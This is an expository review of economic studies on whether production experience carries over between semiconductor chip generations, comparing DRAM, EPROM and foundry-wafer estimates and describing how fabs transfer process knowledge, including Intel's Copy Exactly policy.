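The small private lead makes this argument stronger than the coefficients alone suggest. Even for the 1M, where carry-over was substantial, most of a subsidised firm's experience with the old chip would have given it no advantage over a newcomer. But the test covers only carry-over from one DRAM generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow had no data to check the industry's wider claim that DRAMs lowered the cost of other kinds of chip. A subsidy may also leave a firm with better management or stronger research, which would help it in later generations whatever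 the value of ρ.

The conclusion on growth concerns theories in which learning by doing makes whole economies richer. Robert Lucas had proposed such learning as a prime candidate for explaining South Korea's rapid growth. Learning about any one product slows down, and Nancy Stokey had stressed that learning contributes to growth if experience with today's products helps firms make more advanced ones. Irwin and Klenow concluded that their 20 percent learning rate strengthened the case for learning as a source of growth, but that the lack of strong carry-over weakened it. Thompson's review of the wider literature, *Learning by Doing* (2010), reached the compatible conclusion that long periods of rising productivity generally involve something other than passive learning (improvement through repetition alone).

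### Why the learning curve becomes steeper

Including the previous generation makes the estimated learning curve much steeper in the two cases where ρ is substantial. For the 16K chip, β goes from −0.488 to −0.848, which raises the learning rate from 29 to 44 percent. For the 1M chip, β goes from −0.293 to −0.619, and the learning rate rises from 18 to 35 percent.

This is because a head start means fewer doublings. If old experience doesn't carry over, total experience doubles more than seven times as production of the 1M chip grows from 1 million to 200 million units. With the 12.8 million units carried over in the earlier example, the total grows from 13.8 million to 212.8 million, or about four doublings. Costs inferred from prices fell by the same amount in either case, so each doubling must account for more of the fall when there is a head start.

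The two versions of the curve imply almost the same total fall in cost but place it at different times:

| Experience with the 1M chip (millions) | Fall in cost without carry-over (β = −0.293) | Fall in cost with carry-over (β = −0.619) |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 49% | 27% |
| From 10 to 200 | 58% | 75% |
| From 1 to 200 | 79% | 82% |

With carry-over, a new chip's cost starts low and falls slowly at first, then faster. The regression therefore finds a positive ρ when inferred costs follow this pattern, and a ρ near zero when they fall steeply from the first sales. This also explains how the standard errors can be so small. If a firm has made 100 million old chips but only 10,000 of a new one, a ρ of 0.001 would add the equivalent of 100,000 new chips to its experience, so making the next 10,000 would hardly reduce its cost. A steep early fall in price therefore rules out even a ρ that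 small.

Anything else that bends the curve affects the estimate in the same way. For the 1M chip, the trade agreement and the 1988–89 shortage kept early prices up, which could produce the slow start that the regression attributes to carry-over. The opposite error is possible for the 256K chip. In Siebert's data, its inflation-adjusted price fell from a peak of $196 to a low of $1.27. If sellers at first charged eager customers more than the model's markup allows for, and then stopped, prices would have fallen steeply at the start for reasons other than learning, and the estimate of ρ would be zero even if carry-over existed.

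The simpler cost model may also distort the shape, because it leaves out how the expected future savings from each chip shrink over the product's life.

For the 16K, the carry-over term seems to capture more than steady technical progress. Adding the term raised the share of variation the model explains from 90 to 95 percent, whereas adding a time trend raised the share only to 92 percent. The 1M result is less secure because carry-over raised the share from 76 to 87 percent, but a time trend raised it to 92 percent. The carry-over term may therefore only be reflecting steady technical progress. For the 64K, the share stayed at 91 percent, another sign that the data were inconclusive for that chip.

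The steeper curve also fits poorly with how chip factories improve. Rising yields usually bring the largest savings early, but in the 1M example, the doubling from 1 to 2 million units lowers cost by only 4 percent, while the doubling from 100 to 200 million lowers it by 32 percent. Such a large late drop suggests that something besides experience was pushing prices down.

The economist Nordhaus describes a general form of this problem in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. Learning is fundamentally difficult to separate from technical progress that would have happened anyway, and its estimated effect will generally be too large. Irwin and Klenow report no estimates of ρ that include a time trend. This is a serious gap for the 1M chip, because a trend alone had reduced its learning rate almost to zero.

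### What the firm constants may absorb

Irwin and Klenow's test includes a constant for each firm, which accounts for any steady percentage advantage in cost. This largely removes the simplest comparison, between firms that made the old chip and firms that did not. Without the constants, ρ would be positive whenever well-run firms tended to make both chips, even if no experience carried over. But the constants may also remove part of any real carry-over.

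Suppose that making 256K chips taught a firm how to train operators and keep its clean rooms clean, and that this made every 1M chip it produced 15 percent cheaper. That is carry-over in the ordinary sense, but in the regression it would only lower the firm's constant by 15 percent, and ρ could still be zero. The constants could also absorb a lasting improvement in final yields. Irwin and Klenow also did not test whether firms with more experience of the old chip had a steeper learning curve on the new one.

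Irwin and Klenow argue that old experience is not a fixed advantage, because production of adjacent generations overlapped considerably and firms kept adding to their old experience. Siebert's data confirm the overlap: 16 of the 23 firms that sold the 256K also made both the 64K and the 1M, and large producers such as NEC, Hitachi and Texas Instruments sold neighbouring generations at the same time.

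Overlap between generations helps to separate ρ from the constants only if a firm is still learning things from the old chip that help it make the new one. By the time the new chip arrived and sales of the old one began to fall, firms had usually been making the old one for years. If the lessons that transfer are the early ones, a firm will have learned them before the new chip goes on sale. The old chips it makes during the overlap will then add nothing, and the estimate of ρ will be low even though the old chips it made earlier helped.

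Researchers can still detect a fixed stock of old experience from the shape of the curve, but only if its benefit fades in the way the equation specifies. Irwin and Klenow tried other ways of combining a firm's own experience with that of other firms, and their conclusions held. They report no similar check for combining experience from old and new generations.

The estimate of ρ for the five-volt 16K chip is slightly below zero. This gives some reason for concern about the test, because the chip had the same capacity as its predecessor, the original 16K, and might seem the most likely of the seven cases to show transfer. Changing the voltage may have made more of the old know-how useless than the chip's name suggests. Or the know-how may have transferred in full and lowered firms' costs by a steady percentage, which the constants would have absorbed.

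Siebert and Zulehner favour the view that little experience carried over. They describe production technology as specific to each generation, since firms needed new plants with different equipment, and cite Irwin and Klenow's low estimates as confirmation. New equipment explains why the settings of an old machine would lose their value, but firms could still have benefited from knowing how to bring a new plant into production.

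### Whether the sample is biased

Firms choose which generations to make, which could also hide carry-over. A company without experience of the old chip would probably enter only if it had some other advantage, such as an excellent design. The newcomers in the data would be better than average, so their lack of experience would seem to matter less than it did. The firm constants correct for this only if the advantage lasts for the chip's whole life.

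Irwin and Klenow repeated the test using only firms that made both the current and the previous generation. They state that the results were virtually identical, though they do not report the figures. Their estimates therefore do not depend on unusually good newcomers. The similar results also fit the use of constants, which make the test rely mostly on changes in each firm's costs over time and little on differences between firms. But the restricted sample still includes only firms that chose to continue. A firm that would have carried over little from the old chip had good reason to leave before making the new one, and if it left, neither sample shows what its costs on the new chip would have been.

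## Later estimates and why they disagree

Economists who studied the question after 1994 mostly found more carry-over than Irwin and Klenow had, although they looked at different products and did not all measure the same thing. The most direct conflict is over the step from the 64K memory chip to the 256K, where Irwin and Klenow estimated zero carry-over. In 2010, using data from the same consulting firm, Dataquest, Siebert found that doubling a firm's 64K experience produced more than half the reduction in 256K chip costs that doubling its 256K experience did.

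### From the 64K chip to the 256K

Siebert's data run to 1996, four years beyond the earlier study's, and contain 611 observations, each of one firm in one quarter. He explains the price of the 256K chip by four measures of experience: the number of 256K chips the firm had made, the number other firms had made, and the same two totals for the 64K. He controls for the firm's current output, the prices of silicon, labour and energy, and lasting differences between firms. The exponents in the table are comparable to β, and the last column gives the change in cost when each kind of experience doubles.

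| Kind of experience | Exponent | Standard error | Change in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 256K output | −0.341 | 0.123 | −20.9% |
| Own 64K output | −0.196 | 0.116 | −12.7% |
| Other firms' 256K output | 0.047 | 0.009 | about +3% |
| Other firms' 64K output | −0.187 | 0.011 | −12.2% |

The estimate for a firm's own 64K experience is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level. The range within two standard errors runs from a saving of 26 percent per doubling to a small increase in cost. A simpler version of the model, which ignores how sales of one chip affect the prices of neighbouring chips, gives a firmer estimate. The saving is then 12.2 percent, and the exponent is about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

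The two estimates for other firms look much more precise but are harder to believe. Taken literally, a firm learned about as much from a doubling of its rivals' 64K output as from a doubling of its own, yet its costs rose when its rivals made more of the chip it was currently making. Siebert suggests that firms need time to absorb what their competitors know, which could explain an effect of zero but hardly an increase in cost. The total for "other firms" is nearly the same for every firm in a given quarter, so these two variables reflect the passage of time about as closely as they reflect learning. The industry's 64K total was still growing fast when the 256K was new and expensive, and it levelled off as the 256K became cheap, so the two would have moved together even if no firm had learned from another.

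Siebert's test accounts for a steady fall in price over time better than the original did. His equation includes a countdown of the quarters each firm has left in the chip's life. He uses it to represent the future savings a firm expects from producing today, but it also absorbs the steady fall in price. Irwin and Klenow had no such term in their estimates of carry-over.

Siebert describes his result as support for theirs. That is defensible for carry-over in general, but they had found no carry-over between these two chips.

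### One stock or two curves

The two results may both be correct descriptions of the same factories, because the studies combine old and new experience differently. Leaving out other firms' output, their equations are roughly:

single stock: cost = constant × (new experience + ρ × old experience)^β

separate curves: cost = constant × new experience^β × old experience^δ

Irwin and Klenow combine experience with old and new chips into a single stock, so the head start from old chips fades as the firm makes more new ones. Siebert gives old experience its own learning curve, with exponent δ, so doubling old experience lowers cost by the same percentage whether the firm has made a thousand new chips or a hundred million.

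Suppose a firm doubles its experience with the old chip from 100 million to 200 million units. The table compares the resulting saving on the new chip under the two equations. Both use Siebert's exponents, and the single-stock equation also uses an illustrative ρ of 0.1.

| Experience with the new chip (millions) | Saving, single stock | Saving, separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12.7% |
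| 10 | 13% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 5% | 12.7% |
| 200 | 2% | 12.7% |

The equations agree at around 10 million new chips and differ greatly after that. They also differ at the start of production, which is probably why the earlier estimate was zero. If the separate curves are correct, a firm's cost falls by 54 percent between its first 100,000 and its first million new chips, however many old chips it has made. With 10 million units carried over, the single-stock equation predicts a fall of only 3 percent over the same range. A regression based on that equation would therefore tend to put ρ close to zero and include the benefit of old experience in the firm's constant.

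Siebert's estimate may still be wrong. He also gives each firm a constant, so only the 64K chips that a firm made while it was also selling the 256K can affect his estimate of δ. The price of the 256K was falling fastest in those years, for reasons that may have had little to do with the 64K. His countdown and his measure of 256K experience should account for some of that fall, but if they miss part of it, he will attribute that part to growing 64K experience.

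The separate curve also gives no cost for a firm that has never made the old chip, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In Siebert's list of producers, four of the 23 firms that sold the 256K (AT&T, LG, Nippon Steel and Sanyo) had not sold the 64K. His figure applies to a firm that already makes the old chip and makes more of it, so it doesn't measure how far an established producer was ahead of a newcomer.

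Siebert relates experience to the price in dollars, so each doubling of experience lowers the cost by a fixed dollar amount, which he converts into a percentage at the sample average. The 256K sold for an average of $13.83 in his data. If he converted at about that price, a saving of 12.7 percent is roughly $1.76. The chip's price eventually fell to $1.27, which is less than that saving. The 12.7 percent can therefore only be an average over the chip's life, and it must overstate the dollar effect at the end.

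Comparing firms late in a chip's life could settle the matter. For two firms that have each made 200 million 256K chips, one with twice the other's 64K experience, the separate curves imply that costs still differ by about an eighth, while the single stock implies almost no difference. Neither study reports fitting both equations to the same data.

### Firms that sell neighbouring chips

Siebert's main interest in 2010 was a different problem, which economists call cannibalisation. When a firm makes more 256K chips, it also lowers the price of its 64K and 1M chips, because customers can switch between them. A firm that sells all three will therefore hold back its output, and an economist who looks only at the 256K will misjudge the firm's costs.

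His averages show how large the error can be. An extra million 256K chips in a quarter lowered the price of a 256K by about 30 cents, a 64K by 34 cents and a 1M by 27 cents. In an average quarter, a firm sold 2.6 million 256Ks, 1.4 million 64Ks and 2.6 million 1Ms. Selling one more 256K therefore cost the firm about 79 cents in lost revenue on its other 256Ks and $1.19 on its 64Ks and 1Ms. At the average 256K price of $13.83, a model that ignores the effect on 64Ks and 1Ms implies a marginal cost of $13.04, and a model that includes it implies $11.85.

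When Siebert included neighbouring chip generations, the learning rate from a firm's own 256K output rose from 11.7 to 20.9 percent, partly because the same saving in dollars is a larger share of a lower cost. The difference between the two rates is significant only at about the 10 percent level in his test on 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

The carry-over rate barely moved, from 12.2 to 12.7 percent, but the value of old experience relative to new experience depends on the model. Siebert stresses that learning across generations is only about half as strong as learning within one, although the two are equally strong in his simpler version.

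An earlier paper, Siebert's *Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle* (2002), shows even more clearly that the estimates depend on the model. It applied the same idea about neighbouring products to the 64K chip, using 293 observations. This time, including neighbouring products lowered the estimated learning rate from 51 percent to 28 percent.

The difference comes mostly from how he treated competition. In 2010 he assumed Cournot competition, as Irwin and Klenow had. In 2002 he estimated how competitive the market was from the data, using a number that is 1 for Cournot competition and 0 for perfect competition, in which no firm expects its own output to affect the price. His estimate was 1.09 when he ignored the neighbouring chips and 0.25 when he included them.

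This number multiplies the whole deduction for lost revenue. In the 256K example, applying 1.09 to the 79 cents gives a deduction of 86 cents and a marginal cost of $12.97. Applying 0.25 to the full $1.98 gives a deduction of 49 cents and a marginal cost of $13.33. Including the neighbours therefore raises the inferred cost, whereas it lowered it under the Cournot assumption, and the effect on the learning rate also reverses. This may not be the whole explanation, because the papers also differ in the chip they study and in other details. Still, Siebert set out this mechanism in 2002 and predicted the lower rate from it, then predicted the higher rate in 2010, and his results matched his prediction each time.

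Siebert assumed in the 2002 paper that there was no carry-over, rather than estimating it. He justified this by citing Irwin and Klenow and a later book by Kenneth Flamm, which also described learning as largely confined to one generation. Treating the paper as further evidence against carry-over would therefore count the 1994 result twice.

### Foundry wafers, 2004 to 2019

The most recent estimate, by Goldberg and colleagues, comes from a different part of the industry: foundries that make chips for "fabless" firms, which design chips but own no factory. The data come from the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade association that surveys its members each quarter about the wafers they buy. The survey gave 17,089 responses for 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of all wafers made for fabless firms. The economists combined the responses into 1,847 observations, each for one supplying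 country, technology and quarter. A technology is a combination of wafer size and line width (the size of the features on the chip, such as 90 nanometres).

In the February 2026 version of their paper, they measure experience with a single stock, as Irwin and Klenow did. With their preferred estimates filled in, it is:

experience = 1 + own output of this technology + 0.18 × own output of all other technologies + 0.14 × foreign output of this technology

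All outputs are cumulative, and the 1 only keeps the stock above zero. The standard error on the 0.18 is 0.06, so two standard errors on either side gives a range of about 0.05 to 0.31. The estimate hardly changes when the economists leave foreign output out of the stock (0.17) or assume that foundries compete on price instead of quantity (0.21). Within this family of models, it is well above zero.

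The estimated learning rate is much less stable. It is 4.5 percent when only a foundry's own output of the same technology counts as experience, 12.4 percent when its output of other technologies also counts, and 22.3 percent when foreign output counts as well. These rates are not directly comparable, because each is the fall in cost from doubling a different measure of experience. Suppose a foundry has made 100,000 wafers in a new technology and 1 million in others, while foreign suppliers have made 700,000 in the new one. If the foundry makes another 100,000 and everything else stays the same, its cost falls by 4.5 percent in the first version, 5.8 percent in the second and 8.2 percent in the third. The saving from the same extra output therefore less than doubles between the first version and the third, although the learning rate rises nearly fivefold.

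Goldberg and colleagues identify carry-over from differences between suppliers in how many technologies they offer, when they began each one and how close the technologies are in line width. With carry-over, a supplier with long experience in nearby technologies should begin a new one at a lower cost. They estimate cross-border learning from prices at entry. When China began selling 90-nanometre wafers, for example, it charged much less than Taiwan and Japan, which had started earlier, and its price then fell more slowly. That slow decline would imply slow learning in a model without spillovers, but in a model with them, China starts partway down the learning curve. Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule out that China also subsidised its foundries' first years of production, although they found the same pattern for other countries that entered late.

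This approach can detect a lasting advantage in making a particular product, which Irwin and Klenow's firm constants removed. Goldberg and colleagues give each country one constant for all its technologies and each technology one constant for all countries. If Taiwan makes 65-nanometre wafers unusually cheaply compared with both its other wafers and other countries' 65-nanometre wafers, the difference remains in the data and can count as carry-over. But anything else that made Taiwan good at that technology, such as better machines, can count as carry-over too.

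The equation also gives no credit for other suppliers' experience with other technologies, so the whole weight of 0.18 is the incumbent's private lead. In the two DRAM generations where Irwin and Klenow found substantial carry-over, an old chip gave its maker a private lead worth about an eighth of a new chip in one generation and a twelfth in the other. Some of the difference between these figures and the higher foundry estimate may come from the equation, since a newcomer that could learn from its rivals' older technologies would have a smaller gap to close.

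Four features of the data limit what the estimate can say about carry-over between generations:

- It pools all other technologies, newer ones included. If work on 65-nanometre wafers teaches a foundry how to make 90-nanometre wafers more cheaply, that raises the estimate, although nothing has passed from an old generation to a new one.
- The survey does not name the foundry, so the economists treat each country as a single supplier, and Europe counts as one. They argue that this matters little where one company dominates, as TSMC does in Taiwan. Elsewhere, knowledge that moved from one foundry to another in the same country would look like carry-over within a firm.
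- The data start in 2004, when foundries had already been making the older technologies for years. If the missing output was large, each recorded wafer stands for more experience than it appears to, and the true weight is lower than 0.18.
- Memory is left out altogether, so the estimate neither confirms nor contradicts the DRAM results.

The prices also measure different things, since a DRAM buyer pays for working chips and a foundry's customer pays for wafers. Foundry contracts often set a minimum yield, below which the foundry must replace the wafers for free. One contract with TSMC required 65 percent on the first 300 wafers. Above the minimum, a better yield gives the customer more working chips per wafer but need not change the wafer's price. Buyers reported yields of more than 75 percent on most orders from 2005 to 2008. If experience from earlier generations mainly improves yields,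 wafer prices will show only part of the benefit.

### EPROMs and Intel's long lead

Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, examined EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power and that users can erase and rewrite. Like DRAMs, they come in generations of increasing capacity. He called carry-over between generations "pervasive" and thought it gave the firms that moved first an advantage. He suggested it might be one reason Intel had led the EPROM market generation after generation.

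"Pervasive" describes how widely the effect occurs, and an effect could occur in every generation but be small in each, so the word can't be compared with a ρ of 0.13 or a saving of 12.7 percent. As with DRAMs, Gruber found that firms learned mainly from their own production but also from rivals, and that it made little difference whether those rivals were domestic or foreign. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, he found some sign that Japanese firms had a steeper learning curve.

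By itself, Intel's lead is weak evidence that experience carries over from one generation to the next. *Product Innovation and Persistence of Leadership* (1990) presents a model of the industry in which firms settle into three strategies for when to enter each new generation, and the pattern of market shares repeats. The model includes learning by doing, but the pattern repeats because of when firms choose to enter. A company that always enters first will usually lead early on, whether or not it learned anything from the previous generation.

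In DRAMs, by contrast, Siebert's list of producers shows Intel selling every generation from the 4K to the 1M, and then none. Five generations of experience did not keep it in that market. Intel's market position is consistent with carry-over being stronger in EPROMs than in DRAMs, but also with Intel having other advantages in EPROMs that it lacked in DRAMs.

### Which firms adopt the next process

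All of these estimates infer costs from prices, so they depend on assumptions about competition. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, avoided this problem by studying which semiconductor manufacturers around the world adopted a new process technology. Firms with production experience in the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt it. Experience with older generations had no detectable effect, and neither did the knowledge of other firms in the same region.

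A study of adoption can pick up benefits that sales data miss, such as a shorter wait for the first saleable chips, but it does not measure how much the experience was worth. The association also doesn't prove that experience caused the adoption, because a firm that invested in the last process may always invest early or have customers who always want the newest chips. Cabral and Leiblein also found that large firms and memory makers were more likely to adopt. The result for memory makers fits the old claim that memory was a "technology driver", but these firms also compete on how many bits they can fit on a chip, so they have the most to gain from smaller features.

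### The estimates side by side

| Study | Product | Treatment of earlier generations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, 1994 | DRAM, 1974–92 | Added to a single stock with weight ρ | Substantial for two of seven chips; zero from 64K to 256K |
| Gruber, 1998 | EPROM | Tested for learning between generations | "Pervasive" |
| Cabral and Leiblein, 2001 | Semiconductor processes worldwide | Preceding generation kept apart from older ones | Preceding generation predicts adoption; no evidence that older ones do |
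| Siebert, 2002 | 64K DRAM | Left out by assumption | No estimate |
| Siebert, 2010 | 256K DRAM, data to 1996 | Separate learning curve | 12.7% lower cost per doubling of 64K experience; no significant effect from two generations back |
| Goldberg and colleagues, 2026 | Foundry wafers, 2004–19 | All other technologies added to a single stock | Each unit counts for 0.18 of a unit in the same technology |

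The results cannot be averaged because a ρ of 0.18 and a saving of 12.7 percent per doubling are in different units. Converting one into the other requires knowing how many old and new chips the firm has made.

The form of the equation doesn't explain everything either. Goldberg and colleagues used a single stock, the form that gave zero for the 256K, and still found carry-over. One likely reason is that they used fewer constants. Another is that the products differ. A foundry serves many customers with related processes, while a DRAM maker in the 1980s moved to a new chip about every three years. The studies do not overlap enough to separate these explanations.

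### What recurs across the models

Both studies that separate experience with the last generation from experience with older ones find an effect only for the last, which is the most consistent finding in these estimates. One study uses prices and the other uses decisions to adopt, so an error in the model of competition could not have produced both results. But the evidence is thinner than this agreement suggests. Siebert mentions the result for two generations back without giving the figures, and firms that made the chip before last had usually made the last one too, which leaves few cases that could reveal a separate effect.

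If only the neighbouring generation matters, the foundry estimate of 0.18 is probably too low for that generation, because it is an average over all other technologies. If the closest technology accounts for a third of a foundry's other output and the rest contribute nothing, its weight would be roughly three times 0.18, or a little over a half. This figure is rough, since the economists gave every pair of technologies the same weight and say that their data do not support a more detailed analysis.

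Old experience also tends to count for less than new experience. This is clear in the foundry data, where the weight is far below 1, and in all seven of Irwin and Klenow's estimates. Siebert's preferred model gives the same result, but the gap between his two exponents is not much larger than either standard error, and his simpler model shows no gap.

Most of the studies also find that firms learn from one another. Goldberg and colleagues note that a foundry learns about seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign wafer in the same technology, but that foreign output is often more than seven times as large. A country that enters late can gain more from this foreign output than from its own experience with older technologies.

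Siebert concludes that knowledge "fully depreciates after one generation", which is a stronger claim than his regressions support. Suppose that a firm learned from the 16K chip how to keep particles off its wafers, then used the same methods for the 64K and the 256K. Its 64K output would already reflect how much it had practiced those methods, so its 16K output would not help explain its 256K costs. The coefficient on 16K output would be zero even though the firm was still using what it had learned from that chip.

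## What carries over inside the factory

The price studies treat experience as a quantity that a firm builds up by making chips. Inside a factory, it consists of specific knowledge, such as how a particular machine behaves, which settings suit a given step, and what usually causes a pattern of failures. A new generation of chips makes some of this knowledge useless and leaves the rest intact, which may be one reason estimates of carry-over vary so much between products.

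*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) examines how firms introduce new manufacturing processes. It uses data from a University of California, Berkeley study of chip factories (fabs) around the world, and follows two companies in detail under pseudonyms. Supreme Technologies was introducing a process for memory chips, and Multiplex Electronics was introducing one for logic chips.

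### Machines and recipes

A manufacturing process is made up of modules, which are groups of related steps such as etching or adding metal. A new process usually combines modules that the fab already runs, new modules on machines it already has, and new modules on new machines. Existing modules are the easiest because engineers already know both the machine and the settings. With a new module on a familiar machine, they have to find new settings but already know the machine's quirks. With a new machine, they have to learn both together, and they often can't tell which is causing a problem.

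Settings are fragile even when the process stays the same. Intel (1998) reported, in a manufacturing issue of its technology journal, that the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect on the results. Settings that depend on such small details are unlikely to work on a different machine.

Part of a recipe (the specified sequence of steps and their settings) carries over. According to Appleyard and colleagues, 50 to 55 percent of the steps in a typical new process are new, so a little under half are old. But steps affect one another, and even familiar modules often behave unexpectedly next to new ones. Suppose a process has 100 steps and any two of them might interact. The table shows how many of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of two old steps, which engineers have already seen working together.

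| Process | Share of steps reused | Share of pairs already familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme's new process | about 10% | about 1% |
| Typical new process | 45–50% | 20–25% |
| Multiplex's minimum target | 70% | 49% |

Most pairs of steps in a real process barely affect each other, so the last column is only an illustration. But it shows why a firm that keeps half its steps may keep much less than half of what it knew about the whole process.

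Supreme planned to have its process running in a development fab within two years, but it took three. After eighteen months the company reorganised the core team and kept only one original member. Its managers later concluded that they should have introduced some of the new steps earlier, on a redesign of an existing chip. The company's small development fab and its repeated changes to the chip's design also contributed to the delay. But across the Berkeley sample, processes with a higher share of new steps also took longer to develop.

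### Masks and designs

Yui Kimura's argument that learning is specific to a product applies most strongly to masks, since every new design needs new ones. A design can last longer than its masks, because firms often redraw an existing chip at a smaller size, called a shrink. For DRAMs, Appleyard and colleagues found that firms solved most of the difficult problems on the first design in a new family, such as the first 4M chip, and had fewer problems with later shrinks.

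Multiplex planned its products so that its engineers always had either a familiar process or a familiar design to work from. It made the first version of a new design on a process developed for an earlier chip, and introduced a substantially new process only when it shrank that design. Supreme changed the design and the process at the same time. The amount of experience that carries over therefore depends partly on the order in which a firm changes its designs and processes, and two firms making the same pair of chips could have quite different carry-over coefficients.

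### Finding the cause of defects

Chips fail because particles land on them or because a manufacturing step goes outside its physical tolerances. The second kind, called parametric failure, is the more serious problem in a new process because engineers do not yet understand its tolerances well. Methods of keeping particles off wafers should remain useful for many generations, though smaller features make smaller particles dangerous. Knowledge of the right tolerances is much less useful once the process changes.

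The ability to run good experiments should carry over as well. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argues that fabs learn mainly through deliberate experiments, which random variation in the process can easily spoil. He examined yield data from five fabs and found high levels of this variation, or noise, in all but the best of them. A plant with twice the noise of another needs four times as many wafers to measure the same improvement with the same precision. A plant that has learned to keep its processes steady can therefore improve its next process faster, if its methods also keep that process steady. This would be the "faster yield improvement" that the federal working group claimed in 1987 and that Irwin and Klenow's equation did not test.

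Engineers may learn more from failed chips than from good ones. *Inside the Learning Curve* (Lapré, 2011), a review of research on how organisations learn, cites a study in which the cumulative number of defective units explained improvement better than the cumulative number of good units. The price studies counted chips sold, so they left out nearly all the failures, including those from the months before a fab had anything to sell.

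### People and routines

Written specifications usually cover the recipe that worked. Failed experiments are often recorded only in one engineer's lab book or memory, so companies move people along with the documents. Multiplex brought staff from its production fabs to the development site for six months to a year. Supreme sent fewer people for shorter periods. Knowing what failed last time may still help when the recipe changes, but only if the engineer who knows it is still there and works on the new process.

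Companies can also write down lessons and then ignore them. Before its difficult project, Supreme had studied its earlier transfers and drawn up rules for the next one, including using matching equipment and not changing the receiving fab late in the project. No more than six months before the transfer began, it switched to a different fab that used wafers of a different diameter. Multiplex reviewed every phase of each project and sent the findings to the team working on the next one. Appleyard and colleagues believe this habit helped Multiplex improve, although they saw each company at only one point in its history and could not measure the effect.

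They also doubt that a firm could acquire such skills simply by hiring a rival's best engineers. Lapré describes a similar difficulty within one firm that made tyre cord. One production line, run as a kind of learning laboratory, consistently found ways to reduce waste. When the firm copied the arrangement in other plants, the results fell short of expectations, partly because managers there had not committed to it.

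Recruitment and training are easier to reproduce. Hatch and Dyer (2004), whose work Lapré summarises, found that screening tests for applicants and training in statistical process control were associated with faster yield improvement in semiconductor fabs. Neither practice depends on a particular chip. If these practices lower costs by the same percentage in every generation, the constants that Irwin and Klenow included for each firm would absorb the benefit.

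### Learning through engineering

The main statistical study of learning inside fabs is Hatch and Mowery (1998), *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. An earlier draft, summarised by Appleyard and colleagues, used the Berkeley study's data on DRAMs and other memory, logic and application-specific chips. It tracked the defect density (defects per square centimetre of wafer) of each new process.

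Defect density is more useful than yield for comparing processes because it does not depend directly on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, in which defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, the two are related by:

yield = e^(−defect density × chip area)

A chip of one square centimetre has a yield of about 61 percent at 0.5 defects per square centimetre and 82 percent at 0.2. A chip of twice the area would have a yield of only 67 percent at 0.2, although the process is equally clean.

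Hatch and Mowery found that improvement came from deliberate work to raise yields, not simply from producing more. Early in a process, the total engineering done so far explained yield improvement and cumulative volume did not. Both mattered in more mature processes. Firms could also speed up learning by assigning more engineers to experiments that reduced parametric defects.

Volume is still relevant, since engineers need wafers to experiment on and a firm that expects large sales has good reason to hire more engineers. But cumulative output can be a poor measure of what a firm learned from an old chip. Two firms might each have made 100 million 64K chips, one with 20 engineers working on yields and the other with 200. Irwin and Klenow's equation would assign both the same experience of their own when they began the 256K, even if the second firm had learned far more.

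Three arrangements were associated with better performance: a fab dedicated to development, a development site close to the production fab, and identical equipment in both. The results were much weaker for makers of application-specific chips, which changed their processes often and in small steps. These variables also left some differences between firms unexplained. Well-managed firms may be more likely to build development fabs and match their equipment, and may also have better yields for other reasons, so the arrangements may not account for the whole difference.

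In the Berkeley data, fabs that began a process with a very high defect density found it hard to catch up, especially at the smallest feature sizes. In the single-stock equation, by contrast, a head start fades quickly as output grows. The fabs that started badly may have been worse run throughout, but good management is also an advantage that a firm could take into the next generation.

Appleyard and colleagues estimated the cost of starting with poor yields, using eight processes for the 4M chip and assuming that each wafer cost $1,000. Before counting yield losses, a chip cost about $15. An early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more for each working chip than the producer with the best yields. Entering the market late cost firms even more, because prices fell quickly. Studies that begin with the first sale leave out the value of launching sooner.

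### From development to production

Firms can lose knowledge even within a single generation. Hatch and Mowery point out that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the site where they do the work. When the process moves to a production fab, they have to learn that part again.

In the 1980s, Intel's yields fell every time the company moved a new technology or product into manufacturing, then recovered. Staff called this pattern the "Intel U", after its shape on a chart. Engineers often used these transfers to change machines and recipes. For one generation, Intel's second and third production fabs made many such changes and then spent months catching up with the first. A later transfer delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match those of the original site.

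Intel's solution was "Copy Exactly", which it introduced with its 0.5-micron process. A receiving fab had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them, unless copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. Engineers compared the two sites at four stages:

1. They matched the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures and pressures.
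2. They matched the output of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They matched test structures made by whole modules.
4. They matched the finished product.

If a stage did not match, engineers had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might disturb something nobody was measuring. They could still propose improvements, but an approved change had to go into both the development and production lines within a week or on an agreed schedule.

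The policy was unpopular with engineers who wanted to tune their own factories. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk on the Stanford Technology Ventures Program (STVP) website, an Intel speaker recalls that 21 people at a meeting asked whether they could vote on it. He says he told them they could, but that he had 22 votes.

Intel reported that two new fabs matched the yields of the development line from the start. When a fault appeared in some metal lines, engineers had so few differences to check that they traced it within a week to a typing error in a recipe. This is Intel's account of its own success, and other improvements may have contributed. Hatch and Mowery's result on identical equipment gives the account some support. Appleyard and colleagues describe a similar policy at Multiplex, which aimed for yields within 1 percent of the original site's. Their description is less useful as confirmation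 because the two policies are so similar that Multiplex may have been Intel.

Copy Exactly transfers knowledge between sites within one generation, and Intel warned against using it while developing a new process. It works even when nobody knows why a detail matters, since a fab can copy a bend in a pipe without understanding its effect. The method is of limited help in developing the next generation, when there is no working process to copy yet and engineers need to know which details they can change. The "U" disappeared from Intel's production fabs partly because the development site had already worked through the early problems.

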